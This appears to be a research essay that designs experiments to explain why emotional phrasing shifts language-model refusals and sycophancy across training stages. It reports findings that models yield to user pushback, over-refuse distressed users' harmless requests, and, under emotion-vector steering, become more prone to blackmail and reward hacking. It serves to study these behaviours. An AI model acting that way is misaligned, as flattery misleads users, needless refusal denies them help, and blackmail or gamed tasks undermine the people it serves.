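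In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even "functional emotions" goes too far. They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling. But in people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude. They also note that the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, so a single consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotional state.

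The consistency comes partly from the method, since averaging 1,200 stories yields one vector however much the stories differ. The claim about attention can also be tested. A model computes in fixed steps, but what it attends to in a text depends on its internal activity, which steering changes. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what the model wrote and chose, so their results do not show whether steering with the "desperate" vector narrows its attention.

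This dispute matters little for explaining how models respond to emotional prompts. The learned-pattern explanation only requires that the vectors change how a model replies, and they could do that even if they only represent what emotion words mean.

### From a user's sentence to a different reply

The largest gap in the evidence is that steering is not prompting. Steering applies a push of a chosen size in one direction, usually throughout a task. A sentence such as "I'm desperate" appears once, changes many directions together, and also tells the model something about the user. For a small change, its effect on the log-odds $\ell$ of some behaviour through one emotion is roughly

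$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_e} \times \left[a_e(x') - a_e(x)\right]$$

where $a_e$ is the activity of the vector for emotion $e$, $x$ is the plain request and $x'$ is the emotional one. The steering experiments provide estimates of the first factor for blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. The Tylenol prompts show that a change in the user's message can alter the second. Sofroniew and colleagues did not combine the two for an ordinary request with an emotional sentence added, so they did not test whether such a sentence changes accuracy or refusals through these vectors.

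They came closest in the blackmail test, where they ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each. The "desperate" vector was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began to reply. But six versions are very few, and a version that makes Alex's situation more desperate may also give him more reason to act.

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, did use prompts. He gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four impossible coding tasks and then one of eight follow-up messages, with 20 runs for each message. Replies contained signs of a shortcut in 11 of the 20 runs after the "pressure" message and in none after the "calm" one. However, the pressure message stated that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", and "narrow shortcut" was one of the phrases counted as a sign, so a reply could be counted just for repeating the prompt. A message meant to induce shame did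 not include this permission, and none of its 20 runs showed signs of a shortcut. This is some evidence against an effect of emotion alone, although if the true rate were 14 percent, 20 runs would still produce no cases about 5 percent of the time.

Emotional wording changes a model's internal activity. In *TEMPER* (2026), emotional versions of mathematics problems shifted the activity of four models three to four times as far as neutral rewordings did. The measurements were averaged over the whole text, so the emotional words themselves must account for part of the shift. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its effect. In Usman's experiment, the "pressure" message moved the model's activity least from the calm condition. The "urgency" message moved it furthest but produced signs of a shortcut in only 3 of 20 runs.

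Evidence about refusals is even more indirect. The "angry" vector was active in Claude when it refused to help exploit children's brain development, and when it reasoned about a request to make a game more addictive for low-income players. Anger could contribute to the refusal, or the vector could be active only because people in the pretraining text sound angry when they refuse. In either case, the assistant's anger is a reaction to the request, not to the user's tone.

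## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Let $x$ be a request with a neutral sentence added, and let $x'$ be the same request with an emotional sentence instead. The emotional effect $E$ is the change in the log-odds of a substantive answer. It has three parts, one for each term in the earlier formula:

$$E = \ell(x') - \ell(x) = E_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{E_h}{\beta} + \frac{E_s}{\beta}$$

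The learned-pattern explanation attributes the effect to $E_{\mathrm{ref}}$, objective misalignment to $E_h$, and data mismatch to $E_s$ or the supervised safety examples. Counting replies measures only the total effect, so an experiment has to measure or change one part at a time. Researchers have run versions of several such experiments on sycophancy, but only parts of them on emotional wording.

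### Prompts that isolate the emotion

All the experiments can use the same set of prompts. The requests are ordinary (a soup recipe), harmless but dangerous-sounding, or harmful. The last two kinds can come from established test sets such as JailbreakBench, XSTest, OR-Bench and HarmBench, which Miao and colleagues used. Each request appears in four versions: on its own, with a neutral sentence added, with a calm statement of the user's situation, and with an emotional sentence. The three added sentences are about equally long. For the ibuprofen question, the calm statement could be "My hands have been shaking since this morning," which mentions the symptom but not the terror.

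A neutral message is an important control. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models a short moral story with a verdict prewritten in the assistant's turn, added another user message, and asked for the verdict again. In the neutral message, the user said only that they had been looking at the question again that evening. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B reversed the prewritten verdict after this message 46 percent of the time on average. Without the control, all such reversals would have looked like yielding to the user. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) used a similar control to study signs of distress in models' replies. When neutral messages such as "Okay" replaced "No, that's not right", frustration scores stayed flat over the conversation, so conversation length alone did not raise them.

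If objective misalignment is right, emotional wording should make models answer harmful and dangerous-sounding requests more often but have little effect on the soup recipe, where there is no rule to outweigh. Data mismatch could predict more answers or fewer, and someone must count how often emotional requests in the safety data receive answers to know which. If the learned-pattern explanation is right, models should respond to emotional wording as their base models do, and the effect should extend to ordinary requests because it doesn't depend on rules.

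Comparing percentages across kinds of request is the main danger, because openly harmful requests start much further from the boundary between answering and refusing than borderline ones do. Researchers should therefore also measure the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer and a fixed refusal. When they classify complete replies, they still need a category for those that offer sympathy but no answer. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1 to 5, but no grade clearly fits a reply that consoles the user without refusing or helping.

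### How many requests are enough

Suppose a model leaves 5 percent of harmless requests unanswered after a neutral sentence and 10 percent after an emotional one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study with separate requests in each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

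requests per condition. With 128, the number of harmless requests in Miao and colleagues' test, the chance of detecting it would be only about one in three.

Using the same requests in both conditions can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. About 155 pairs are enough if the emotional sentence only turns answers into non-answers, never the reverse, but pairing doesn't reduce the number at all if replies to the two versions are unrelated. Running the same questions repeatedly doesn't replace adding new ones, as the first rudeness study showed.

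Comparisons between kinds of request need larger samples. An unpaired study needs about 730 requests in each of the four groups to show that emotion raises non-answers from 5 to 10 percent for dangerous-sounding requests but leaves them at 5 percent for ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues found mostly small shifts in accuracy, which need even larger samples to detect. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 percent would take more than 8,000 questions per condition, about six times as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

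### Testing every released stage

The easiest experiment, which needs no new training, is to run the prompts through every released checkpoint (saved version) of one model and record where $E$ appears. If the learned-pattern explanation is right, $E$ should be present after pretraining and change little afterwards. If data mismatch is the cause, $E$ should appear when safety examples enter the training, which in Olmo 3 is during supervised fine-tuning. If objective misalignment is the cause, $E$ should appear or grow during preference training.

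Olmo 3 is one of several open model families that make this possible. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with all its training data and a separate model for each stage of post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that covers pretraining through reinforcement learning and includes data mixtures and code. SmolLM3 is also fully open. Tülu 3 publishes its post-training stages and data, but it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists staged checkpoints of OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, so researchers could also test whether the effect changes with model size. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five smaller open models on 30 November 2026, but all five are base models.

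Researchers have traced sycophancy through these stages, with conflicting results. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three tests to Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 and concluded that preference training is probably not the main cause. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy in Olmo 3 more than doubled during preference training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies from Olmo 3 7B in both studies.

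| Test | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct maths or medical answer (Yang) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sharing the user's opinion (Yang) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image (Yang) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Dropping a correct multiple-choice answer (Blank) | not tested | 12 | 32 | about the same |

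The stage with the largest increase differs by test. It is the final reinforcement learning for shared opinions, supervised fine-tuning for self-image, and preference training for multiple-choice answers. The base model scored highest on maths and medical questions. The first and last rows both measure how often a model gives in to pushback, yet preference training added 3 points in one and 20 in the other. Low starting rates don't explain this difference, because the increases are still 0.14 and 1.24 in log-odds. The two studies used different questions and different pushback, so a test of how each stage affects responses to emotional wording would need several kinds of request and several phrasings before researchers could attribute the effect to one stage.

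Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the wider disagreement. They distinguish how far a user's claim pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If $g$ is the answer's lead over the alternative in log-odds, the alternative can overtake it only when

$$\text{push} \geq g$$

A model that favors its answer more strongly will change it less often, even if a claim shifts its preference by the same amount. Across the 13 checkpoints, every base model already deferred to a claim inside the question. Dropping an answer after the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. For emotional prompts, $E$ is how much the emotion shifts the model's preference, and $g$ is how strongly the model favors refusing over answering. Comparing requests with similar $g$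 would show whether a training stage changed the model's response to emotion or only made its refusals firmer.

Training stages also differ in more than one way. In Olmo 3, a tenth of the prompts in preference training concern safety, so an effect that appears at that stage would fit either data mismatch or objective misalignment. Yang and colleagues point out that models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the supervised data. Preferences can therefore influence a model one stage early. Pooling several model families adds another problem, because training methods can differ between them. The "aligned" checkpoints in *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, come from direct preference optimisation in some families and from reinforcement learning in others.

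Even a base model may have learned from AI assistants. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Huang and Cai found that a stated opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon a verdict before this stage, and 59 points more likely 2,000 steps into it. A fair test of patterns learned from human writing should therefore use a checkpoint from before midtraining. Such a model rarely produces usable replies, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it assigns to prewritten ones.

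The stage test should compare $E$ request by request as well as on average, because an average can hide changes in which requests are affected. Across 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, Huang and Cai found that most models already yielded before post-training, but the base models' responses were little help in predicting which questions the finished models would yield on. When predicting the responses of Tülu 3 8B, using its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error, compared with 19 percent for a different model trained from the same base. If the effect of emotional wording follows the same pattern, its size could come from pretraining while post-training determines which requests it affects.

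### Scoring fixed replies with a reward model

Objective misalignment makes a claim about rewards, which researchers can test without generating any replies. They would write an answer $A$ and a refusal $R$ for each request, then score both with the neutral and the emotional sentence. The quantity to measure is

$$D = \left[r(x',A) - r(x',R)\right] - \left[r(x,A) - r(x,R)\right]$$

Objective misalignment predicts that $D$ is positive on a reward model for helpfulness, meaning that refusing loses more reward when the user is desperate. The other two explanations don't require this loss to change. A separate safety score could reveal a form of data mismatch in which the scorer penalises harmful answers less when the request is emotional. Adding a sympathetic answer and a reply that only sympathises to the comparison would show whether judges prefer comfort without information.

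Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, ran part of this experiment. They had GPT-4o answer 127 questions and scored the same answers with three reward models, both with and without a description of the user. The table gives the change in score in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| Reward model | Distressed, vulnerable user | Driven, assertive user |
|---|---|---|
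| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

For DeBERTa and Skywork, describing the user as confident lowered the scores about as much as describing the user as distressed, so most of the change seems to come from having any description. A bonus or penalty shared by every reply to a prompt has no effect on training, so these scores do not support the inference by Harry and colleagues that a model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork would learn the opposite. Harry and colleagues scored one answer per question and no refusals, so $D$ is unknown.

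A researcher could also get $D$ wrong by presenting the replies in an unfamiliar format. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on an ethics test with one template and between 0.693 and 0.787 with another. A reliable result would still apply only to assistants trained with that reward model or a similar one. A positive $D$ also would not entirely rule out learned patterns, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which may already associate distress with help.

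### Adding emotional examples to the safety data

Researchers could test the data mismatch explanation by filling the gap in the safety data and checking whether the effect disappears. One copy of a model would receive extra emotional safety examples during supervised fine-tuning, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with answers. The control copy would receive the same requests and replies, with neutral sentences in place of the emotional ones. Both copies would then go through the original preference training. To check whether the first copy's learning generalizes, researchers should test it on emotions and phrasings absent from the new data, much as Miao and colleagues reserved two templates from each family for testing.

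If data mismatch is right, fine-tuning on the emotional examples should shrink $E$ more than fine-tuning on the neutral ones, and $E$ should stay small. If objective misalignment is right, $E$ should shrink after fine-tuning but grow again during preference training, because the reward still favours helping a desperate user. Fine-tuning on the emotional examples could also shrink $E$ if the learned-pattern explanation is right, since the examples could counteract a habit from pretraining. Reducing $E$ this way would therefore not show that a gap in the data caused the problem.

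Removing examples from the safety data is a more precise test of over-refusal. If the model refuses harmless requests from distressed users because distressed requests in that data mostly receive non-answers, deleting those examples should make it answer more of these requests. Deleting the same number of non-answers to neutral requests should have less effect. Over-refusal that comes from pretraining would remain after either deletion.

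Outsiders can do this kind of retraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2 1B from midtraining through reinforcement learning with published settings, once for a treated model and once for a control. An experiment should train each version several times with different random seeds, because runs on the same data can differ and even thousands of replies from one run cannot measure that variation.

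The new examples must stay out of the preference data at first, because there they would change the reward as well as the coverage. The replies in both copies should also come from the same model, because the source of the replies can affect sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues show. Some Olmo 3 preference pairs automatically favour a reply from Qwen3-32B over one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. Qwen3-32B was itself 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller model.

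Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the data involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. The preferred replies were no more agreeable than the rejected ones, and when only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6 percent of the time. Preference training can therefore make a model sycophantic even when the labels don't reward agreement. By analogy, an effect of emotion that appeared during preference training would not by itself confirm objective misalignment, and training on a dataset with no emotional requests could still change how a model responds to them.

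### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Another approach is to find the training examples that cause a behaviour, remove them and retrain. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this on a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning with about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples by their estimated influence on each of seven behaviours, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and compared the results with those from removing examples at random.

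Targeted removal of training examples clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal. Refusal also did not increase when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding or only on reasoning problems, and adding the top refusal examples to the coding data brought it back. Removing the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible for telling users that their feelings are valid did not reduce that behaviour, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained such wording. Rosser and Lee still suspect that fine-tuning taught it, through an influence spread over many examples.

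This difference matters for distressed users who receive no answer, because explicit refusals may come from a limited set of examples that researchers can find and change, while replies that only sympathise may not come from such a set. However, Rosser and Lee used a small adapter and a sample of about 1 percent of the data, and they did not compare calm and distressed versions of the same request.

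*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by the method and retraining the model reduced this compliance, by 63 percent according to Blank and colleagues' summary. *Predictive data debugging*, also from Goodfire, reports that preference training on the Olmo and Tülu 3 data improved general performance but made models less robust to some harmful requests. This is the trade-off described in the objective misalignment explanation, although neither result concerns emotional wording.

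When Blank and colleagues applied the same tracing method to sycophancy, removing 60,000 examples had little effect. When tracing fails to find responsible examples, the influence may be diffuse, it may come from an earlier stage, or the method may not work. Researchers can help check the method by planting a known cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which led the model to give misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. When an AI judge read each example and removed nearly all the bad ones, the rate fell to zero. A compute-intensive method based on influence functions, which estimate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the model, lowered the rate only to 12.2 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for random removal. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and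 inaccurate on large networks.

Finding influential examples also doesn't explain their influence. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to select data that raised or lowered misalignment, but did not convincingly explain what the most influential examples had in common. A possible next step is to trace an emotion vector instead of a reply. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes how to trace a direction in a model's activity back to training data. But a direction can partly track vocabulary. The datasets that most strongly activated Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". A search for desperation could similarly return every example with the word "desperate", whatever the model learned from it.

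### Changing the weight on helpfulness

To test objective misalignment most directly, researchers would train several copies on the same data and change only the weight $w$ on the helpfulness score:

$$E(w) = E_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{w\,E_h}{\beta} + \frac{E_s}{\beta}$$

The effect should grow with $w$ only if emotion changes the helpfulness term. Doubling the weight on safety tests for data mismatch in the same way. In the earlier example, the harmful request had a reference term of +2, a helpfulness term of +1 and a safety term of −6, and the plea added 2 to the total. Doubling one weight at a time gives these results.

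| Source of the plea's effect | $E$, original weights | $E$, helpfulness doubled | $E$, safety doubled | Compliance with helpfulness doubled, plain and emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective misalignment | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11.9% and 88.1% |
| Data mismatch | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11.9% and 50.0% |
| Learned pattern | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11.9% and 50.0% |

Doubling helpfulness moves the plain request closer to the boundary, which increases the plea's effect on compliance from 22 percentage points to at least 38 under every explanation. The percentages alone would therefore seem to support objective misalignment even if it were false. The weaker form of objective misalignment, in which emotion does not change the helpfulness term, predicts only this increase in percentage points.

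This experiment needs a training method that scores helpfulness and safety separately. Olmo 3's preference training has no helpfulness weight to adjust, so researchers would have to replace that stage with reinforcement learning on two rewards. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes part of such a setup. On harmless prompts, its method averages a general reward model's score with a score from a judge that discourages refusal. The weights in that average would be easy to change, but both scores favour answering, so the experiment would also need a safety score for harmful prompts.

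Raising one weight also increases the total reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training would move the copies different distances from it. The length and style of their responses might differ too. Researchers should report each copy's distance from the reference model and compare checkpoints at which the distances are similar. They should also measure $E$ at several values of the weight, because a steady increase is harder to explain by chance variation in training than a single difference between two models.

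### Removing the emotion while keeping the sentence

The last experiment leaves the emotional sentence in the prompt but removes its emotional representation inside the model. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the emotion vectors, and let $\bar h_{\mathrm{neutral}}$ be the model's average activity on neutral sentences. At each token of the prompt, researchers would replace the activity $h$ with

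$$\tilde h = h - VV^{\top}\left(h - \bar h_{\mathrm{neutral}}\right)$$

One experiment sets the emotional part of the model's internal activity to its neutral average and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model still responds to the emotional sentence, these emotion concepts are not necessary for the effect, which would count against the stronger version of the learned-pattern explanation. The cause might instead be the facts in the sentence or simply its presence in the prompt.

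If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because either a reward that favoured desperate users or unbalanced safety data could have taught the model to use the concept of desperation it already had. Repeating the intervention on the base model would help tell the explanations apart. If the effect comes from learned patterns, the intervention should remove a similar effect there. If either of the other explanations is right, the base model should have little effect to remove. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* suggests that the comparison is feasible. Steering Qwen 2.5 1.5B toward desperation raised the measured activation of desperation by 879 units in the base model and 876 in the instruction-tuned one, though these figures don't measure its influence on refusals.

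Removing a representation can damage others. The 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's study sum to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions, but removing that many can still overwrite a large part of a small model's activity. Random directions are a fair control only if removing them disturbs the activity by a similar amount. Researchers should also check that the model can still solve ordinary problems, report what the emotional sentence said and refuse plainly worded harmful requests. If emotion acts through word choice, as Sun and colleagues propose, removing it could change how often a model writes "sorry" without changing whether it helps. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes removing the whole span of emotion vectors among its controls and remeasures the baseline in every intervention run.

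### The predictions side by side

The tests of training stages and reward models are a natural place to start because they need no new training. If the effect is present before midtraining and $D$ is near zero, that would favour learned patterns. If the effect first appears in preference training and $D$ is positive on the reward model that the developers used, that would favour objective misalignment and justify the extra work of changing the weights. Both explanations may also be partly right, in which case the experiments can estimate how much each contributes.

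| Experiment | Objective misalignment | Data mismatch | Learned pattern | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross emotion with request type | More answers where a rule applies, little change elsewhere | Direction depends on how safety data treats emotional requests | Same direction as the base model, including on ordinary requests | Equal pushes change percentages by different amounts |
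| Test every stage | Effect appears or grows in preference training | Effect appears when safety examples enter | Effect is present before midtraining | Stages differ in data, method and the models that wrote the replies |
| Score fixed replies | Refusing costs more helpfulness when the user is emotional | Helpfulness gap stays the same, but the safety penalty may shrink | No change required | Format affects scores, and the assistant may have had another reward model |
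| Add emotional safety examples | Effect shrinks, then returns in preference training | Effect shrinks and stays small, more than with neutral examples | Effect may shrink if new examples outweigh the old pattern | A remedy need not reveal the cause, and new preference data also changes the reward |
| Raise the helpfulness weight | Effect grows in log-odds | No change in log-odds | No change in log-odds | Percentages can rise in every case, and training may move the model further |
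| Remove the emotion representation | Effect may shrink in the finished model, with little to remove in the base model | Effect may shrink in the finished model, with little to remove in the base model | Effect shrinks in both models | Removal may damage other abilities or only change the wording |
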